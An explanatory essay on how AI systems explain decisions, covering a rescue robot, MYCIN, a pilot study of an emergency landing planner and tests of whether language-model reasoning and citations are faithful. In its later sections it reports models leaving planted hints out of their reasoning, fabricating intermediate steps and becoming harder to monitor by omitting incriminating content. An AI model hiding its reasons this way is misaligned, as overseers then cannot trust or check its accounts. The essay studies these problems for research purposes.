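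An operator may also dispute the costs. If the chance of an emergency is 31 percent, sending a team is right when a missed emergency costs more than 2.25 times as much as a needless dispatch. Someone who knows the zone contains a school might well think it does. If the ratio were 10, the threshold would be 9 percent. The robot would then recommend a team for every zone before it had any readings, since one zone in ten has an emergency. The formula also assumes there are enough teams. With only one team, the coordinator has to compare the zones.

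### One decision in several forms

The table shows how a display could present the logic behind the decision to send a team, using the original 80 percent estimate.

| Form | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Trace of rules | Start at −3.17 bits. Image shows damage: add 2. Sensor A signals: add 1.58. Sensor B signals: add 1.58. Total above −1: send a team |
| Score with its threshold | Probability of an emergency 80 percent; send a team above 33 percent |
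| Contrast with the rejected option | Expected cost of sending a team 0.2; of holding it back 1.6 |
| What would have changed the decision | Without both ground sensors, no team |
| Written chain of steps | The image shows damaged buildings. Both ground sensors also signal, so an emergency is likely. Missing it would be worse than a wasted trip, so a team should go |

The trace lets the operator check every step and find the ones that used a bad input. Because this trace includes the weights, the operator can also leave out the ground sensors and see that the total drops below the cutoff. But it doesn't explain why those weights or the cutoff of −1 were chosen. A trace may also omit rules that did not apply. If the robot has a rule that discounts old images, and the rule did not apply because this image had no date, the operator may never learn of it.

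### MYCIN's missing reasons

MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on treating infections, was an early system that could display its rules on request. It asked the doctor questions about the patient, and the doctor could reply by typing WHY or HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) reproduces a session in which the program asks whether the patient caught an infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, the program replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism, lists what it has already established about the organism, and prints the rule it is trying to apply. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule gives strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) for a particular family of bacteria.

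Typing WHY again moves one step up the chain, showing that MYCIN needs the category to identify the organism. Typing HOW moves down the chain. When the doctor asks how MYCIN got the result of a laboratory stain, it prints "You said so" with the number of the question.

MYCIN could give these answers because its programmers built every rule from a library of 60 basic functions, each with a template for turning it into English, and because the program recorded each goal, the rules it tried, and the clause on which a rule failed. To explain why it had not reached a particular conclusion, MYCIN could use this record to show what had prevented the relevant rules from applying.

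William Clancey then tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, he recounts his surprise at how little the explanations could help a student. His best-known example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under 8. The drug accumulates in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth, but MYCIN contained only the rule. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls writing an essay in April 1975 that asked why this simple rule was so hard to understand.

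The missing reason matters most when a case is unusual. A doctor treating a seven-year-old for a life-threatening infection might accept stained teeth if there is no good alternative drug. With the rule alone, the doctor can't weigh the staining against the infection. Clancey's original report, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, makes the general point that experts can break a rule in a difficult case because they can reason about its justification.

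MYCIN also could not give a medical reason for the order of its questions. Sometimes the person who wrote a rule had arranged its clauses according to a sensible diagnostic strategy, but the program had no record of that strategy. In other cases, the questions followed the order in which the rules had been entered. A student reading a trace could not tell which parts of the sequence were worth imitating.

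More seriously, Clancey found that the certainty numbers in rules about causes of disease generally mixed probability with a judgement of costs and benefits. One rule, for patients with bacterial meningitis who are taking steroids, gave the bacterium *E. coli* a certainty of 0.4. That number could partly reflect how likely *E. coli* was and partly how important it was to consider it when choosing a treatment, and a doctor who saw the number could not separate the two.

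Suppose the rescue robot combined its probability and its costs into a single "priority" figure. If the operator then learned that everyone had left the zone, so that a missed emergency would do much less harm, they could not correct the figure to account for this. If the display showed a probability and a threshold instead, the operator could keep the probability and raise the threshold.

Justifications are hard to add to such a system because, as Clancey reports, doctors often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct. In the 1970s his group had thought of a justification as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. By 1993 he described it as a rationale supplied after the fact, which helps people understand why someone wrote the rule and improve it. This is a weaker standard, but it seems sufficient for many practical purposes. For example, the rationale for the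 robot's threshold is that a missed emergency is twice as bad as a needless dispatch. The operator can notice that this ratio is wrong for an evacuated zone even without proof that it is correct in general.

### Margins, alternatives and possible changes

A score beside its threshold is the quickest of these displays to read, and it shows the margin. A coordinator with few teams can see that 80 percent is well above the 33 percent threshold and that 37 percent is only just above it. The display does not show the costs behind the threshold or the sources behind the score. The wide margin can therefore mislead, because in this example it depends entirely on two sensors that the same attacker might have compromised.

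Comparing the recommended option with the rejected one shows the consequences of each. With all the evidence, holding the team back has eight times the expected cost of sending it. Without the ground sensors, the expected cost is 0.69 for sending the team and 0.62 for holding it back. This reverses the recommendation, but the two costs are so close that a coordinator with an idle team may reasonably send it anyway.

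People may also want to know why the system chose one zone over another. Suppose there is only one team, and a neighbouring zone has the same damage on the satellite image but no ground sensors. The system could explain that the chosen zone has two sensor signals and its neighbour has none. This explanation is correct and short, but it leaves out what the zones share. If the image is out of date, the chosen zone's figure falls from 80 to 50 percent and its neighbour's from 31 to 10. An operator who saw only this explanation would not know that either figure depended on the image.

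The statement of what would have changed the decision is the most useful one for an operator who already knows that the ground sensors are compromised, because it directly answers their question. But it needs careful wording. "If the image had not shown damage, no team would go" could mean that there was no image, in which case the probability is 50 percent and the team still goes, or that the image showed an undamaged area, in which case the probability is 20 percent and the team stays.

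A display also has to select which changes to mention. In the example, the team would still go if any one source were removed, whether the image or either sensor. As with duplicate sources, a program has to test removals in combination to find that removing both sensors changes the decision. The decision would also change if a needless dispatch were considered more than four times as bad as a missed emergency, but a program that varies only the evidence will not find this.

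A written chain of steps can include reasons that the other displays leave out. The one in the table explains why a team should go even when an emergency is less likely than not, and a similar sentence could have given the reason for the tetracycline rule. But written steps are less precise. "An emergency is likely" could mean 57 percent or 80 percent, and the text includes no weights that would let the operator recalculate. If a language model writes the steps, they may not describe what the model did.

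### The Emergency Landing Planner experiment

Pilots face a similar decision when bad weather, a technical failure or a medical emergency prevents a flight from reaching its destination. They are then responsible for choosing another airport. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) describes such diversions as rare but very disruptive and costly. NASA developed the Emergency Landing Planner to help pilots choose. It calculates possible routes, estimates the risks of the flight, approach and landing, and ranks the options.

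*An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014) tested what happens when the planner displays its risk estimates and the reasons for them. In an earlier simulator trial, many pilots preferred a long runway even when a shorter one had better weather and winds, and those who made a poor choice for this reason tended to crash. Ho, Koltai and Johnson suggested that these pilots might have chosen differently if they had known the risks.

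Twelve commercial pilots each worked through six scenarios around Denver, two with each of three displays. The basic display showed the weather, runway details, a map of the route and the quality of the airport's facilities. The second added a colour-banded risk value, such as a 34 percent chance of completing the approach and landing on the first attempt. Values of 40 percent and below were "unacceptable", and 41 to 55 percent was "poor". The fullest display added separate ratings for the flight, the approach and the runway, with a short reason for each. It might show a runway as unacceptable because the crosswind was too high for a safe landing.

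In three scenarios, the pilot and the planner had the same relevant information. In the other three, the pilot had information the planner lacked: a passenger needed medical care, a windshield had shattered, or the cabin had lost pressure. The planner's estimate of the chance of a safe landing could still be correct, but the best airport might be one with a good hospital or repair crew.

During training, the researchers told all the pilots that the planner did not account for an airport's resources or the state of the passengers. Every pilot therefore had a general explanation of how the planner worked, and the experiment measured what explanations of particular cases added.

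For each scenario, the pilots rated the safety of five options, ignoring the reason for the diversion. They then ranked the options using everything they knew. The researchers listed the options in random order so that the order would not reveal the planner's preference.

Trust rose with each addition to the display, but only the difference between the basic and the fullest display was statistically significant. The pilots did not rate the fuller displays as significantly more "transparent". They rated their trust once for each display, after both scenarios, so the scores cannot show whether the pilots trusted the planner less when it lacked an important fact.

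Pilots also agreed more with the planner's safety ratings, and again the only significant difference was between the basic and fullest displays. Some increase was to be expected, since the added information included the planner's ratings on the same scale the pilots used.

The pilots' rankings provide a better test because agreement was desirable in only some scenarios. Ho and colleagues compared each pilot's ranking with the planner's and with a pooled ranking made from all the pilots' answers. In the table, 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

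| Comparison | Basic display | Risk value added | Reasons added |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the planner, equal information | 0.500 | 0.783 | 0.750 |
| With the planner, pilot knows more | 0.200 | 0.158 | 0.417 |
| With the pooled ranking, equal information | 0.708 | 0.624 | 0.850 |
| With the pooled ranking, pilot knows more | 0.715 | 0.650 | 0.475 |

Across all displays, the pilots agreed with the planner much less when they had information that it lacked (0.258, against 0.669 with equal information). This difference was significant and suggests that they used the extra information.

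The two rows for scenarios in which the pilot knew more than the planner are less reassuring. When the display included reasons, the pilots agreed more with the planner and less with the pooled view of their colleagues. Ho and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have been too convincing. The planner's reasons covered the flight, the approach and the runway, so a pilot could find them all sound and still overlook that the passenger needed a hospital.

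This is only a possibility, because the changes in agreement with the planner between displays were not statistically significant, and each figure in the table is based on about a dozen rankings. The pooled ranking is also not an independent standard, although the report labels it as a subject matter expert's. The researchers note that the pilots may have valued the extra information differently.

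The displays had no significant effect on the pilots' workload or on their confidence, which was high throughout. Workload was lowest with the risk value alone, and the researchers suspect that pilots relied on the number and spent less effort on the other information. If so, the lower workload was not necessarily an improvement. Workload was somewhat higher when the pilots knew more than the planner, though this too could be due to chance (p = 0.079).

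All twelve pilots preferred the display with reasons, and one said "it helped me catch something that I would have otherwise missed". The pilots also said they mostly understood the recommendations, but the researchers did not test their understanding, for example by asking them to predict the planner's rating of a new runway.

The conditions were very different from a real emergency. The pilots clicked through slides without a time limit, had no aircraft to fly and no dispatcher to consult, and used unfamiliar maps. Several struggled to set aside the reason for the diversion when judging safety. The study gives some evidence that reasons increase trust and agreement but cannot establish that they improve decisions. A later experiment with a flight planner looked more closely at how pilots check the planner's advice.

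### Readable and unreadable rules

A system can also learn from pilots' decisions how to choose an airport. *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* (Quintero Guzman, Suchan and Djartov, 2026) compares a neural network with two systems that learn IF–THEN rules. The data came from a survey in which 46 people ranked three airports in each of twelve scenarios. The researchers expanded these to 7,140 scenarios by making new combinations of airports and scoring them by their similarity to the originals.

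One rule system used a range for each factor. In an invented example, a rule might recommend an airport if the crosswind is below 15 knots and there are at least 500 metres of runway to spare. This system predicted the preferred airport correctly in 78.3 percent of cases, compared with 82.2 percent for the neural network. The other rule system reached 86.3 percent by using ellipsoids, which are stretched and tilted regions in a space with one dimension for each input.

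Quintero Guzman and colleagues conclude that the ellipsoid system offers the best balance of accuracy and transparency, but they also describe its conditions as difficult to interpret. That difficulty seems more relevant to a pilot. The models had 21 inputs, and defining a general ellipsoid in 21 dimensions takes 252 numbers (21 for its centre and 231 for its shape). Nobody could check such a condition during an emergency, even if it is written as an IF rule. A rule made of ranges needs at most 42 numbers, and a pilot can compare each range with a single instrument reading or runway figure.

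The readable rules were therefore 8 percentage points less accurate. Lee and See had this kind of trade-off in mind when they suggested that a simpler algorithm might sometimes be better. But accuracy here means agreement with labels that a formula generated from twelve survey scenarios. The figures do not show which system would choose the safest airport in a new emergency, or how much pilots would gain from being able to read its rules. Learned rules also lack justifications, as MYCIN's rules did, and they have no author who could supply them.

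### The plan and the search behind it

How much of a system's logic people want to see may depend on whether the system is working. *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency* (Zou and Borst, 2026) studied this question for software that routes drones around crewed aircraft near airports. It distinguishes "operational" transparency, which covers the proposed route, its purpose and its expected outcomes, from "engineering" transparency, which covers the routes the algorithm explored, the scores it gave them and its search steps. "Domain" transparency covers limits that apply to any route, such as battery range and no-fly areas, and connects the other two.

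They asked twelve air traffic controllers and twelve drone experts to rate the usefulness of 20 items of information. The participants considered a simple conflict with one drone, a complex one with several drones, and a case in which the software failed to find a route. Both groups rated operational information significantly higher than engineering information overall. One controller wanted to know why the system proposed a route and what its disadvantages were, in effect a contrast with other routes, but did not think a trace of how the system had found the route would be useful.

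Zou and Borst describe an earlier European project with a similar result. Controllers could see the proposed solution alone, a map of the options the algorithm had explored, or a step-by-step account. They preferred the solution alone because of time pressure, and thought the explanations would be more useful in training.

Operational displays can mislead users about the decision logic. The routing algorithm minimises flight time while avoiding conflicts, and does not account for environmental uncertainty when comparing routes. But the proposed display includes the probability that two aircraft will come too close, so an operator could easily assume that the algorithm had balanced this probability against speed. The Emergency Landing Planner's displays carried a similar risk because they listed airport facilities that the planner did not use in its decisions. A display that includes both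 the system's reasons and other useful facts should distinguish between them.

Controllers rated engineering information significantly more useful when the software failed than in complex traffic, but the drone experts' ratings did not differ significantly between the scenarios at this stage of the survey. All these ratings reflect what participants expected to find useful, since nobody used the displays to manage traffic. The researchers also left the failure case out of the later stage, in which participants saw pictures of the proposed displays.

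Engineering information can still be useful after a failure. Zou and Borst suggest that an operator should look first at the conflict that made the drone change course, then at limits such as battery charge and headwind, and finally at the route search. Their algorithm divides the airspace into a grid and considers only routes along it, so it may miss an existing route if the grid is too coarse. An operator who saw only the aircraft, the battery range and a message that no route was found could wrongly conclude that the drone had no safe way through.

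## Whether the explanation describes what the machine did

Suppose a language model writes the explanations for Lyons's robot. The model recommends a rescue team for zone 3 only because both ground sensors signalled, but the reason it gives is that "the satellite image shows damaged buildings". Without the sensor signals, the chance of an emergency is 31 percent, which is below the threshold. The operator has just learned that the ground sensors are compromised, but because the explanation does not mention them, the operator still sends the team. Another zone may need the team more.

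This operator would have done better with no explanation. Anyone who knew in general that the robot uses ground sensors would have had doubts about zone 3, but the mention of the image removed those doubts. The image does show damaged buildings, and the explanation was wrong only about why the robot made its recommendation.

An explanation is faithful if it describes the process that produced the output. It can be plausible, giving the reader a convincing reason for the output, without being faithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a fixed sign. The car's written reasoning reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believe this will look for a detection failure and leave the classification error uncorrected.

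Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into four properties. Each written step should affect the conclusion, the conclusion should depend on the written reasoning, and the reasoning should include every critical cause but need not include every internal computation. The reasoning should also be sound, meaning logically correct. Barez and colleagues do not strictly require soundness, and it seems better to leave it out, because an explanation that accurately records a model's mistake is still faithful and lets the reader catch the error.

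The text being assessed is usually a chain of thought, the steps a language model writes before its answer. There is some reason to expect it to be faithful, because the model produces text piece by piece and uses what it has already written as input, so a written step can contribute to the answer. But training does not ensure that the steps describe how the model reached its answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that training evaluates a chain of thought by its answer, and that a model can reach that answer without following the written steps.

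### Planting a hint

A tester can detect an unfaithful chain of thought by giving the model a known reason for its answer and checking whether the chain mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) asks a model the same multiple-choice question twice, first without a hint and then with a hint towards a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model changes its answer to C, Young counts the hint as having influenced it. A judge, usually another language model, then reads the chain of thought and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

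The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers for which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. If a model answers 100 questions, switches to the hinted option on 40, and acknowledges the hint on 10 of those, its rate is 25 percent, because the other 60 questions are excluded.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In some of their prompts, they rearranged the options in the example questions so that the correct answer was always in the same position. The models often chose that position on new questions. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent, and the models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

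Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to work through problems at length before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested two of these with six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. When further training by reward made models use hints more, they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2 percent of cases.

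Young repeated the test on 12 models with published parameters, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, and the chains acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied with the kind of hint and the method of judging, as the table shows for the five hints that consisted of text.

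| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to a keyword search and a panel of models |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose C in an earlier conversation" | 35.5 percent | 68.6 percent |
| A professor believes the answer is C | 53.9 percent | 97.3 percent |
| Data attached to the question gives C as the answer | 69.9 percent | 60.4 percent |
| The automatic grader expects C | 77.7 percent | 80.6 percent |
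| An illicitly obtained answer key gives C | 79.4 percent | 88.4 percent |

The large difference for the professor's opinion probably arises because the two methods define acknowledgement differently. The keyword search accepts any statement that a professor believes something, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. If a chain mentions the professor's opinion but sets it aside and supports C on other grounds, the keyword search counts it as faithful and Claude may not. The choice of judge also changes the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve by keyword search (98.9 percent) and seventh by Claude's judgement (68.3 percent).

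These figures therefore don't show that reasoning models have become more honest since 2025. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8 percent, nearly twice the earlier figure. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge applied a broader definition, and that the model may have changed. A model that wavers between two options may also switch to the hinted one for an unrelated reason, and the test would then wrongly count its failure to mention the hint as unfaithful.

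By Young's rough keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 percent of their chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. The models were prompted to select one option, so a short answer without reasons was a natural response, though Young describes the gap as suppression. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer will miss most of the acknowledgements.

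### Cutting and altering the steps

A tester can also alter the model's chain of thought. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut chains short after each sentence and asked the model to answer from what remained. If the answer stays the same however early the chain is cut, the model may have chosen it before writing the reasons.

*LIFT* (2025) states the test as a formula. For a question q, an answer a and written steps r₁ to rₙ, the importance of step i and everything after it is

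log p(a | q, r₁, …, rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the answer has a probability of 80 percent after the full chain and 20 percent when the tester removes the last three steps. The difference is 2 bits. If the probability is 80 percent both times, the difference is zero and the last three steps contributed nothing.

Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into the chain, and in one problem this clearly affected the answer. In that problem, 30 percent of a population own a television and 24 percent of those own at least four. In the original chain, the model multiplied the two figures and got the right answer, 7.2 percent. When the researchers changed the second figure in the chain to 20 percent, the model continued from the mistake and got 6 percent. That was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67 percent instead.

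In other cases the chain hardly affected the answer. The table gives results for four of the eight sets of questions that Lanham and colleagues used. The last two columns show roughly how often the answer changed, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the places where the researchers interfered with the chain.

| Questions | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Effect of cutting | Effect of a mistake |
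|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28 percent | 43 percent | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions from a civil service exam (LogiQA) | 42 percent | 43 percent | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 68 percent | 71 percent | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96 percent | 96 percent | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the easy science questions, the model was nearly always right without reasoning, and interfering with its reasoning rarely changed its answers. On the logic questions, the reasoning influenced the answers without making them much more accurate.

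Lanham and colleagues tested two other ways in which a chain might help without describing the reasoning. Replacing the chain with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, which suggests that the extra text does not help just by giving the model more time to compute. Paraphrasing the chain left accuracy almost unchanged, which suggests that the exact wording does not carry a hidden code.

In tests of 2023 models, a model with 13 billion parameters relied on its chain of reasoning more than one with 175 billion did on seven of the eight sets of questions, probably because the larger model could answer more questions without written steps. On addition problems, the models also relied less on their chains as they got larger or the sums got easier. This suggests that a newer model may not need a chain that its predecessor needed.

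If the answer stays the same after the chain of thought is cut, the model may have guessed the answer and invented reasons for it. Or it may have carried out the same steps internally, so that the chain describes them correctly but isn't needed. Removing one of two duplicate sensors is ambiguous in the same way, because the output stays the same even though the sensor carries real information. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful. If the answer changes, this shows only that the text mattered, because the text may still omit another cause.

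Researchers usually test only cases in which the model's final answer is correct, but users most need to know what the model did when its answer is wrong. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which studies altered reasoning steps together with the model's internal states, follows this practice.

Readers can sometimes spot an unfaithful chain without special tools. Barez and colleagues describe a model working out the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 centimetres. It wrongly calculates the third side as 16, but later adds the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. The written calculation would give 33, so the model must have reached the right answer, 30, some other way.

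### Looking at the internal computation

Researchers can compare a model's account more directly with what happens inside it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal path estimates the sum while another works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

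That description correctly explains why 36 and 59 make 95, but it misstates how Claude calculated the sum. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but had to find its own way to do it. Claude gave the description after answering, in reply to a question, so this does not show that a chain of thought written before an answer would be equally wrong. Models also differ in how they add. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and propose that the models add by manipulating the helix.

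Anthropic also studied chains that lead to an answer, and found both faithful and unfaithful ones in the same model. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, its chain was faithful, and the researchers found an internal step that represented the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and chose intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. In one case that Barez and colleagues describe, the hint was that the answer was 4, and the model produced an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would give 4.

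A model may contain an internal step that does not affect its answer, so researchers change the step to see whether the answer changes too. Claude answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identified the state before naming its capital.

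A rescue coordinator could not use this method during a mission. Anthropic says that it captures only a fraction of the computation, that the tools may introduce errors, and that analysing a few dozen words of input takes hours of human work.

A less resource-intensive method is to use a probe, a small program that learns to predict something from a model's internal states. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) found that probes could predict whether a model would use a hint before it wrote any reasoning. These probes performed as well as a language model that read the entire chain of reasoning, and probes applied after the chain did better. But someone has to decide in advance what a probe should look for, so an operator who does not suspect a hint or a faulty sensor would have no reason to train a probe for it.

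### Whether the source exists, supports the sentence and influenced the answer

Language models that search for documents often cite them. A reader may want to know whether each cited source exists, whether it supports the sentence that cites it, and whether the model used it to produce that sentence.

Whether a source exists is the easiest thing to check, because an invented one usually leads to a broken link or a title that nobody can find. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, note that invented sources are especially common in models that cannot search, such as early versions of ChatGPT. To check whether a real document supports the sentence, somebody has to read it, though researchers often use a program that estimates whether the document implies the sentence.

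Two measures summarise the results. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statements they accompany. Citation recall is the share of all statements that have a correct citation. Suppose an answer makes ten statements, eight of them have one citation each, and six of those citations are correct. Precision is 6 out of 8, or 75 percent, and recall is 6 out of 10, or 60 percent. If the answer had only one citation and it was correct, precision would be 100 percent but recall would be only 10 percent.

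Neither measure shows whether the important statements have citations. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a reader asks how long Gabby, a character in *The Choice*, is in a coma. The response cites documents for the word "novel" and for the title, which was already in the question, but none for the answer, three months. Even if all five citations were correct, giving a precision of 100 percent, the reader would have no source for that answer.

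A correct citation may also point to a document that did not affect the answer. Wallat and colleagues imagine a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then finds and cites a document that states this. The citation is correct because the document supports the sentence, but it is not faithful because the model would have written the sentence anyway. If the model instead cited a document about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation would be neither correct nor faithful.

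By their definition, a citation is faithful if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. The answer may look the same whether or not the document had that effect. Some systems write the whole answer before searching for supporting documents. Their citations cannot be faithful in this sense, but may still be useful evidence that the answer is right.

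Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model designed to answer from retrieved documents. They collected short statements that the model had supported with a citation, typically two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". They then added each statement to another document, where it had no factual context, and asked the question again. The model repeated the original statement in 63 to 70 percent of cases. In those cases, it cited the altered document 12 percent of the time if the document was random, 57 percent if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it before, and 55 percent if the model had cited it for something else.

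This is fairly strong evidence that the model sometimes attaches a citation because the words match. The 57 percent figure is the success rate of a planted phrase in documents that were already relevant, so it does not show that 57 percent of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful, although the paper's abstract comes close to claiming this. Command R+ wrote an answer without citations before writing a version with them, which may have encouraged it to look for matching words. Wallat and colleagues studied only this model and acknowledge that others need testing.

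How much an unfaithful citation matters depends on how the reader uses it. A reader who only wants to know whether Berlin is the capital can check the cited document, wherever the model got the fact. But suppose the rescue robot cites field report 1 for a blocked road when the model relied on report 2. An operator who learns that report 2 is forged would not know from the citation to reconsider whether the road is blocked. A removal test, in which the operator deletes report 2 and asks again, would help, though the model might then get the same statement from another report.

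### The dispute over whether such explanations are good enough

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought should not count as an explanation unless someone has verified it. Their best argument is that readers cannot tell whether a chain is faithful by how convincing it is, as Claude's claimed calculation of a cosine shows. They also worry about how other researchers use these chains, and estimate that 217 of 1,000 recent papers, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, treated the text as an account of the model's internal process and built methods or safety claims on it. GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

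Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a chain that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because any short text has to leave out most of what happens inside a model. They tested three small models and found, as others had, that at least 80 percent of the chains failed the hint test. But when they replaced these failed chains with three dots, the answers often changed, in up to 60 percent of cases for one model and one kind of hint, so many of the chains had contributed to the answer.

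They then measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the chain. The direct effect is the change in the probability of the hinted answer when they add the hint but keep the chain the model wrote without it. The indirect effect is the change when they leave the hint out but insert the chain the model wrote after seeing it. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.2 with neither change, 0.5 with only the hint, and 0.4 with only the new chain. The direct effect is then 0.3 and the indirect effect is 0.2. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was statistically significant for all three models on every set of questions, even though the chains did not mention the professor.

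This shows that the chains affected the answers, but it does not help the reader much. The professor's opinion may lead the model to write an argument for C, and that argument may make C more likely, but the reader still does not find out about the professor. An explanation that omits a compromised sensor is just as harmful to the operator whether one calls it unfaithful or incomplete.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 chains would mention the professor was close to 90 percent. They take this as a sign that single chains are incomplete. But if each chain independently had a 13 percent chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 chains would be 89 percent. In that case, someone who read a single chain would usually miss it. The small models' chains rarely mentioned hints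 in the question's data or in visual marks, however many chains the models wrote. The language model that judged the chains found only 31 percent of the mentions that the researchers had found by hand. The researchers repeated their main tests on chains that did not contain the hint's words, and the findings did not change.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asks a more practical question, whether a chain contains enough information for developers to monitor a model, and concludes from its experiments that it might. It suggests treating the chain more as a scratchpad for memory and planning than as a story about the model's reasoning. A model that must write down intermediate results to solve a problem has to put them where a monitor can read them. Lanham and colleagues' results on algebra problems fit this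 argument, since the model was much less accurate without its chain and often changed its answer when they interfered with it.

Difficulty alone does not make a chain of thought faithful, however. Claude's chain was faithful for the easy square root and false for the cosine, which it could not easily calculate. The argument seems to hold for tasks that a model can do only with written steps, and that range shifts as models improve. The argument is also more useful to a developer looking for signs of misbehaviour than to an operator who wants to know why zone 3 needs a team. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

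*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a chain of thought can serve as an interpretation of a system only if the system reasons using one. If a neural network chooses the emergency zones and a language model then writes the reasons, the scratchpad argument does not apply, because the network did not use that text to make its choice.

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin took a more radical position, urging developers of systems for high-stakes decisions to stop explaining opaque models and build interpretable ones instead. The best argument for this is that a separate explanation must differ from the model somewhere, since one that matched it everywhere could replace it. A user cannot tell whether the two differ in a given case. The rescue robot's column of weights avoids this problem because the system adds the same figures that the operator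 sees.

Many tasks have no readable rules. Someone would have to write them for recognising a damaged building from millions of pixels, or for interpreting a field report in ordinary language. Where readable rules are possible, they may be less accurate, as in the emergency landing study by Quintero Guzman and colleagues, but a small loss of accuracy may be worth accepting for an explanation that cannot misdescribe the decision. Both the loss and the harm a wrong explanation could do have to be measured for each task.

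Developers can also combine the two approaches. Lanham and colleagues describe a method in which a language model translates a question into a computer program, and ordinary software runs it to get the answer. The program is a faithful account of the calculation, although the translation may be wrong. Young objects that this does not work for open-ended questions that nobody can turn into a program.

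The robot's decision is simple enough for such a design. A neural network could detect whether the image shows damage, and a language model could extract facts from field reports. A fixed calculation would then add the weights and compare the total with the threshold. The operator would still have to check the findings against the image and the reports. But the column would show the two ground sensors with their 3.17 bits, regardless of the reasons the language model wrote underneath.

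## What makes an explanation adequate

The column of weights gives a rescue coordinator what they need to judge a doubtful sensor. It is much less useful to a resident who wants to complain that the robot recommended no team for their zone. The resident needs to know what the robot had recorded about their street, and that its designers treated a missed emergency as only twice as bad as a needless dispatch. An engineer investigating why the software missed a collapsed roof needs the image and the damage detector's output, and can spend weeks on them, while the coordinator may have ten minutes.

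Whether an explanation is adequate depends on who is using it, what they want to know, and what they could do with the answer. Designers can decide what to leave out by considering whether the missing fact would change what the user does. The coordinator can do without the satellite's name but needs to know about the two ground sensors, because the decision reverses if both are faulty.

This test is hard to apply because designers cannot predict what the user will know. Lyons's operator had learned that the sensor network was compromised, which nobody could have built into the display. The safest response is to show every source, or group of sources, that could reverse the decision, even those nobody has reason to doubt yet. Users can look up the finer details.

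If adequacy depends on the question, whoever writes the explanation may choose a question that is easy to answer. A company might describe how it treats applicants' data in general when an applicant wants to know why it refused her. Someone other than the company has to decide which question the explanation must answer. Data protection law and the professional standards of intelligence analysts both base that question on what the reader may need to do.

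### Four criteria in conflict

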